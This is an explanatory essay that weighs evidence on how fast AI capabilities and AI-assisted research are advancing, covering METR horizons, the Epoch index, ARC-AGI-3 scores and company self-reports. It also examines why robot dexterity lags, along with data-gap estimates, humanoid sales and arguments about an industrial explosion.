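In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models, including some in the table, by up to 20%. At the faster rate, 20% equals only about a month of growth, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

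The choice of tasks matters more. In early 2026, horizons measured on another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they doubled at a similar rate, about every five months. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program can usually score. The people in the original study had at most eight hours, and METR left out those who gave up or ran out of time. Since slow workers are the most likely to drop out, the hardest tasks may take longer than the recorded times.

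METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether growth sped up again after early 2026. Other researchers have tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its 50% horizon on these tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had estimated that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. That forecast was also too low, but the measure is too different from METR's to extend the series.

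### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores together. A model doesn't have to take every test, provided that enough models take overlapping sets.

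The formula also explains why progress on a single benchmark seems to stall near the top. If *a* is 0.2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ten more points of capability raise the score to 88%, and the next ten raise it only to 98%, though both gains are the same size on the index. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 on the index isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

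| Model | Date | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent continuous speed-up in the last column depends on which models are in the table. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the best score at each date and found that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, using data up to September 1, 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a trend starting from GPT-5's score would have reached about 165 by September 2026, only slightly below Astra's score.

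AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since. This happened around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, an idea that human researchers developed. If AI had been speeding up its own development more and more since then, one might expect the pace to have kept rising. The steady pace is only moderate evidence against this, since harder problems could offset AI's growing help.

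Anthropic has its own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on an Anthropic system card, warns that scores from Anthropic's version aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Even a single model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which was co-founded by François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion. It puts an AI system in small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games.

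The best AI system scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on the same day in September. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and helps determine what it remembers from earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

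The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Both scores are real, but the 99.9% score measures the model together with a harness, the software that OpenAI built around it. Part of the gap between that score and Opus 5's 30% therefore comes from the harness rather than the model. Still, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is very fast, and OpenAI's harness doesn't explain it.

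### What AI companies report about their own research

These benchmarks measure what AI can do, but not how much faster it makes AI research. Most of the evidence on that speedup comes from AI companies. Anthropic has published the most, in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
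|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| How many times faster Claude made a small training program run | about 3, May 2025 | about 52, April 2026 |
| How often a judge preferred Claude's next step to a researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

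Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The company didn't gain four years of progress, though, because it would never have spent four years on those fixes.

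The training-program result is impressive, since a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. But people had chosen the program, the goal and the scoring method. The comparison of next steps comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when researchers had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether its suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore shows that Claude is improving, but not that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

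The 26% figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

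Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come only from rating errors, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

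Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% figure the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models, but a share of the work doesn't measure speed. If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, they would get through the same work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with other tasks would raise that number, while time spent supervising Claude or waiting for experiments to run would lower it.

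Researchers have also used staff surveys to measure the speed-up directly. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity gain in their calculation from a survey of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument omitted the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

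OpenAI made similar claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had also advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but didn't mention this contribution in the model's 81-page system card.

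Anthropic's measurements of overall progress are more modest than its figures for code. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with a runaway explosion already under way, but it doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, such as research running 1.5 times as fast. One reason for the gap is that people haven't sped up as much as Claude. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

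### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can do a research project without a ready-made score to aim for. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question for six days without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

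The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, but their decisions are erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. By contrast, the original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in detail, and the agents couldn't look up the findings, which weren't yet public.

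One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tabular data is receiving data unlike its previous data. Claude Opus 4.8 ran both projects. It had $3,000 per project for its own model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access, and it could send drafts to AI reviewers.

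The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

The agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. On the tables question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Its author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. All ten rounds of AI review returned a weak reject, but the agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims, and it finished with 59% of its budget unused. Many of the AI reviewers' objections matched the human experts', so the agent had been told what was wrong but didn't start again.

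Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study also didn't compare the agents with a person given the same six days, who might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money and time unused, and that the main faults were poor choices of data and weak reasoning. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

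The team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a better dataset and used its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. This makes it less likely that one faulty set-up caused the result. Both models are older than Astra and Opus 5.5, so the results may not hold for those systems.

A project by Anthropic gave a very different result. Its agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to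 full-scale models.

Access to a score probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A rising score shows that an idea has worked, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth more effort. How much this weakness would slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress requires such judgement. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

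### The apple-picking model

If AI can make real improvements but mostly easy ones, it could do a large share of the work without permanently speeding up progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach every apple. The fraction of apples left on the tree is

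$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

Here *λ* is the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are how fast each finds apples per unit of money. The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, where people and AI agents can both pick, and the second is the apples left higher up, where only people can.

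Suppose that the robot can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money (*r*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>H</sub> = 0.1). If each works alone, these fractions remain:

| Units spent | Robot alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% |

The robot is far ahead at first but stops with 40% of the apples left, and the person overtakes it after about nine units. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units on the robot, which picks 56% of the apples by then, and the rest on the person. Each unit spent on the person removes just under 10% of the remaining apples, the same share as without the robot. AI has done most of the picking and caused one large jump, but progress afterwards continues at the same rate as before.

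Cunningham and Shetty found this pattern in public attempts to train a small language model faster. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to his training program over two days. About 20 helped, together cutting the training time by about 11%. He called the improvements "real" but not groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to settings. In a public competition to train a model as good as GPT-2, people and AI systems reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. People invented a new training method that saved 21% in one step, while two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each.

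One estimate in the note is that, as of March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms about as much as a week of professional work would. Another estimate in the note is around a month. Either way, running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already made the easiest improvements.

A better model has a longer reach, so each release brings another jump. Releases are now so frequent that a series of jumps could look like smooth growth. An explosion is also possible under this account, if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them improve the next generation by more than one doubling. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements people have missed, which nobody knows.

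The model may understate how much AI could help, because it doesn't count AI that makes human researchers faster and assumes that people's discoveries don't open up new easy improvements for agents. The evidence also dates from early 2026, and AI's reach has probably grown since. Axios reported OpenAI's claim that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But such problems are well defined, so solving them doesn't show that AI can choose good research questions.

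### Whether an explosion has begun

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, has made one of the routines used to train Gemini 23% faster. The older claim that self-improving AI is pure fiction is therefore now wrong, though sceptics can still doubt that such gains will build on one another.

The newer claim that the explosion has already begun goes well beyond the evidence. Besides Altman and Musk, Axios quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In an explosion in Good's sense, each generation would speed up the next, and the public data don't show that. The Epoch index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace.

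None of this rules out an intelligence explosion in its early stages. In *When AI Builds AI*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warn that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. They note that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Greater access has only partly solved this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain even with access to the evidence, because much of it had more than one plausible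 interpretation.

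## Tests and deployments of robots

AI companies mostly measure work done on a computer, whereas Goldberg and Brooks based their doubts on machines that have to handle physical objects. Those machines have improved too, but very unevenly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, and the next day another of the same model won the final in 8.64 seconds. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds, and the fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20. The Associated Press reports in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) that several runners, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line, and that staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. Robots at the games also had trouble hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid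 progress — and flaws* (2026).

### Why handling is harder than running

This contrast is an example of Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from a company that trains AI models for robots, gives an evolutionary explanation. Human ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so people now handle objects effortlessly but can't explain how. A programmer can write down the rules of chess, but not how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. The internet is little help either, because nobody posts instructions for things that everyone can already do.

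The evolutionary account explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. The difficulty itself comes largely from physical contact, as Goldberg argued in 2015. A running robot mainly touches the ground. The head of one robotics company told Understanding AI (2026), a technology newsletter, that "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers can simulate this contact well enough to train a robot to run or do backflips. But an object in a robot's hand may bend, slip or spill, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently.

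Consider a glass of weight *W* that a robot holds between two fingers. If each finger presses with force *N*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, friction can support at most 2*μN*. The robot therefore has to press with a force of at least

$$N=\frac{W}{2\mu}$$

A glass of water might weigh 4 newtons. If the coefficient of friction, *μ*, is 0.5, each of a robot's two fingers has to press with 4 newtons, but if the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each finger needs 10. A robot that presses with 4 newtons will drop the wet glass, and one that always presses with 10 may crush a paper cup. The robot usually can't look up *μ* in advance.

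People rely partly on touch to handle objects. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who studies touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetized, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors. Some nerve endings in the fingers also detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it.

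Humanoid robots can manage some tasks that involve handling objects, and running can be difficult for them. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that one robot at the Beijing games played tennis against a person, which required reacting to shots it couldn't predict. But a racket touches the ball only for an instant, whereas a robot folding a shirt has to control contact that keeps changing throughout the task.

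### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Most of the recent progress in handling objects comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it has some information about what a teapot is and what people do with one. They then train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Finally, they fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of recordings of the task they want the robot to do.

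The recordings come mostly from teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. The operator may move a second pair of robot arms that the first pair copies, or wear a virtual-reality headset and use hand controllers. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, explains that operators typically repeat an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. In a simple version of the method, training then looks for the settings *θ* that minimize

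$$\sum_t \left\lVert a_t-\pi_\theta(o_t,\ell)\right\rVert^2$$

*o*<sub>t</sub> is what the cameras and joint sensors record at moment *t*, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the movement the operator made, and *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the movement the model predicts. The formula measures how well the model copies the operator, not whether it finishes the task. A small mistake can leave a sock in a position that no demonstration included, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong.

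The middle step of the training, in which the model learns from robot recordings, matters a great deal. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned two models on the same household tasks. One had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, and the other had learned only from images and text. The first succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and the second never succeeded. General knowledge of the world was therefore not enough, at least for the model the company tested in 2025.

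Holson listed four weaknesses of learning from demonstrations. Operators can't properly feel the forces on the robot's wrists, can't control its fingers much beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch through them. The fourth weakness is limited precision, which he guessed from videos to be one to three centimetres. Folding a towel is a good task for such a machine because it needs little force and a camera can show whether the grip is right. A robot that only copies its operator is also unlikely to become more skilful than the operator was when using those controls.

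The resulting skills are often narrow. In a simulated test, ETH Robotics Club's *GR00T N1.6* compared two versions of an Nvidia robot model on picking up a Coke can. The general version failed all 20 trials, and the version fine-tuned for that kind of robot succeeded in all 20. A model can therefore score perfectly on a familiar set-up and still have no skill elsewhere. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast, but it had to retrain the robot for every new product.

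Long tasks are harder because errors add up. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 20 steps only 36% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. Robots also have to remember what they have done. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes, but assembling a set of kitchen cabinets can take a person hours.

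### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025, Holson, a roboticist at Brooks's company Robust.AI, published 15 challenges because he thought people wanted robots to do chores rather than kickboxing. Entrants had to submit an unedited, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing a task without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and three to ten years before one could hang up a dress shirt.

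Physical Intelligence announced in December, about three and a half months later, that its robots had completed ten of the tasks. Two other groups completed one each. In the table, PI stands for Physical Intelligence, and unclaimed tasks are those Holson listed as still open in January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Push open a self-closing door (unclaimed) | Pull open a self-closing door (PI) |
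| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Use a key (PI, in an easier form) |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the robot's hand (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

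Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks instead of ten. The extra task is probably peeling an orange, which the company didn't count because its robot used a tool, against Holson's rules. The robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand.

The result was far better than Holson expected, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence hadn't chosen the tasks. It said most of the work was collecting data, which took under nine hours for most tasks. The sock task took about eight hours and 176 successful demonstrations.

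A contest that requires only one good video doesn't measure reliability. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs about two attempts on average to produce a winning video, but a household using it would get a dropped or unfinished sandwich about half the time. According to Understanding AI, the robots also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. Holson warned that they might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

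In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching an egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, sorting a poker hand and getting into a car. Some require fast movement, which the first list did not. Others take several minutes, such as taking out the rubbish or putting on a duvet cover, for which Holson's rules allow a robot 46 minutes. Around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks.

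The missing solutions are some evidence that the new tasks are much harder, and the trouble with nails in Beijing is consistent with that. They are weaker evidence of a barrier, since companies may have had other priorities and nobody has published a series of failed attempts. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, whereas before the first results he thought they were at least 15 years away. He still expects a long gap between a demonstration and a product, and points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

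### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

If robots learn from data, the amount available should give some indication of how soon they will improve. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compares the data available for robots with the text and images used to train large AI models, which he says would take a person about 100,000 years to read or view.

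Goldberg doesn't show the arithmetic, but typical figures give a similar result. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which software divides text. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. A person who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 47 billion minutes, or 89,000 years, to read them. Images would add to the total.

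The largest set of teleoperated robot data Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 100,000 years. He uses this number to show that companies can't produce general-purpose robots by teleoperation at its current pace, not to forecast when such robots will arrive. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce them.

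The calculation assumes that companies keep collecting data at the same pace and that robots need as much data as language models did. If companies instead collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would take ten years. Nobody knows whether the second assumption is true, and a robot model that starts from a language model has less to learn from robot recordings.

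Goldberg doubts two faster sources of data, simulation and online video. Simulation works for flying and walking, but a simulated grip can look right and still be off by a fraction of a millimetre, which is enough to make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but video doesn't record forces or exact finger movements, and researchers can only roughly estimate those movements from the images.

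The roboticist Eric Jang gives the most direct reply in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026). He used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks developers need only a small amount of data from the robot they want to control, and can get most of the general knowledge from other sources, such as video from cameras that people wear while they work and recordings from handheld grippers. Physical Intelligence has also reported that robot models become able to learn from videos of people once trained on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots.

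Jang gives rough amounts for a typical company in 2026:

| Source | Hours | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| Video from wearable cameras | 1–9 million | 114–1,027 |
| Hand-held grippers | 100,000–900,000 | 11–103 |
| Teleoperated robots | 10,000–90,000 | 1–10 |

The total is between about 130 and 1,140 years, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of Goldberg's 100,000. The gap is much smaller than the one he described in 2025, but nearly all of the added data comes from sources that don't record a robot's movements. If Jang is right that such data transfers well, the 100,000-year figure is badly misleading. He cites work by several companies as support but gives no success rates for their robots in unfamiliar homes.

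Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work and collect data while they do it. The robots must be reliable enough to sell, so he recommends combining learned models with older engineering methods, such as calculating a safe path for the arm. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded and has a financial interest in, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way and collected 22 years of data in four years. This is plausible, since it equals about seven seconds per package. He acknowledges that robots that sort packages mostly produce data about sorting packages, so companies have to expand gradually into similar tasks.

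### Brooks on touch and dexterity

Brooks goes further than Goldberg and argues that most companies are collecting the wrong data. He notes that Tesla and Figure, two American makers of humanoid robots, planned to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. In his view, no amount of such video can teach dexterity, because video does not record touch or force.

He supports this with three successes of machine learning. Speech recognition programs usually learn from sound that engineers have first divided into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that telephone companies developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image recognition programs arrange the camera's signal in a grid and look for the same patterns everywhere in it, much as animal brains do. Language models receive text as tokens, which rely on writing, an older human invention for storing language.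 People have long known how to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

Brooks also thinks that robots learn the wrong thing. A typical robot model chooses each movement from what its sensors currently detect. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so robots may need to learn to plan and to respond to touch as they carry out a plan. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has some stake in this forecast, since humanoids would compete with the wheeled warehouse robots his company makes, and he has had to explain to investors why those robots don't have legs.

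The results on Holson's tasks are a serious problem for part of this argument. Brooks had quoted Holson's list of weaknesses with approval and used the tasks to illustrate what robots couldn't do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots were spreading peanut butter and turning keys without force sensors. Holson learned that they judge force from cameras close to the fingers, which show how far the rubber, the knife or the bread bends. The robots thus get information about touch from images, which Brooks had thought impossible or nearly so.

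In Brooks's own example, the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, but much more slowly and after many failures. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand, so she was better off than a robot with only cameras. But the example suggests that a lack of touch makes many tasks slow and unreliable rather than impossible, which also fairly describes the robots' results.

His broader prediction still holds. Robots that work half the time, after days of practice at each task, are far from human dexterity, and none has managed the buttons on a dress shirt or peeled an orange with a bare gripper under Holson's rules. Factories also need durable hands, which more training data can't provide. Brooks reports that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, so most robots still have two parallel jaws or suction cups.

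### Robots sold and work done

Companies now sell enough humanoid robots for their accounts to be informative. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a two-legged robot called Digit that moves containers around warehouses. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, reports from a regulatory filing that Agility has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 robots for three years each, or $100,000 per robot per year. Black notes that this yearly amount is less than the $125,000 cost of the materials in the previous version of Digit.

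The comparison makes the business look worse than it is, because a customer pays the fee three times and Agility buys the materials once. If the new version costs as much to build as the old one, each contract leaves $175,000 for assembly, repairs, support and research. It is uncertain whether that is enough. The filing also concerns future deliveries, which Agility plans to start in the first half of 2027. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Agility had already deployed hundreds of earlier robots.

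Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Unitree, one of the largest, made a profit of 278 million yuan in 2025, according to the robotics newsletter *Approaching robotics hardware takeoff*. After its shares began trading in Shanghai, investors valued it at around $50 billion, more than a thousand times that profit. The next day its founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged that the company hadn't worked out how to make humanoids truly useful.

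Unitree has said that most of its robots go to researchers. Across the industry, industrial and commercial buyers took more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to figures Bloomberg Opinion cites from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. That category includes robots that stand at reception desks, and some of the buyers may be government agencies that want to support the industry, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a shift towards practical work.

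Even robots in factories may do little. Nature's *Humanoid robots step up their game* reports that factories received more than 1,000 Walker S2 humanoids in 2025, and that current systems perform only one or two tasks autonomously. A sensible measure of useful work would be

$$\text{useful work}=N\times h\times s$$

where *N* is the number of robots actually at work, *h* is how many hours a day each one runs without help, and *s* is its speed compared with a person's. Suppose a company ships 1,000 robots, of which half go to laboratories and lobbies. If the rest work 16 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, they do 2,000 person-hours of work a day, as much as 250 people on eight-hour shifts. If they run for only four hours a day, they replace about 63. The shipment figure is 1,000 in both cases.

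Makers of humanoids rarely publish *h* or *s*. Ambi's count of packages is more informative than any number of units shipped, although its machines aren't humanoids, and a few times an hour they drop a package and a person has to help. Agility's quarterly reports may eventually provide similar figures for humanoids.

Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told The Wall Street Journal that of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots, only about $20 goes on the robots themselves, and most of the rest goes on protecting people from heavy, fast equipment. On these figures, halving the price of the robot would reduce the total by only 10%. Humanoids are lighter than most industrial robots and might need fewer barriers. But a two-legged robot has to move its legs very fast to keep its balance, and it falls over if it loses power. Holson therefore prefers robots with arms on a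 wheeled base, at least for early use around people.

### Whether better AI would quickly bring better robots

The slow spread of robots so far might be a poor guide to what happens after AI can do engineering better than people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that advanced AI could start a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages. In the first, which needs no capable robots, AI systems would direct human workers, perhaps telling an untrained person step by step how to repair a machine. Robots would then take over the physical work, and very small machines that build things atom by atom might follow. By the end, the amount of physical labour could double in days.

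*The industrial explosion* suggests that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Good instructions help where people lack knowledge, but they don't supply ten times as much labor or steel. Most of the gain would have to come from better organization, better machines and moving office workers into physical jobs.

The speed of the robot stage depends on how quickly growth itself speeds up. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the number first doubles in one year, and the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings. The first *k* doublings take *k* years, the next *k* take half as long, and so on:

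$$k\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right)=2k$$

The formula reaches infinity in two years if *k* is 1 and in ten years if *k* is 5. Real factories would hit physical limits well before then. A reader of the essay pointed out that a factory running on solar power can't copy itself faster than its panels supply the energy to make new panels and machines.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organization Coefficient Giving, estimates more cautiously that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* explains that he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could copy itself if labour were free. With continuous reinvestment, yearly doubling means that factories, power stations and machines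 must produce about 69% of their own value in new equipment each year, after replacing what wears out. Binder doesn't consider raw materials a hard barrier, and thinks the result would hold even under heavy regulation.

These estimates are about what would happen once robots can do nearly all physical work. They don't show when that will be, which is the harder question, since today's robots still have trouble with fitted sheets. Progress in general AI may help. Jang says that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now do some robotic tasks "quite competently" without special training. In April 2026, he predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027. He expects them to interest a few thousand enthusiasts and not to be very useful at first. His forecast is much more modest than Musk's or Huang's, and it can be checked soon.

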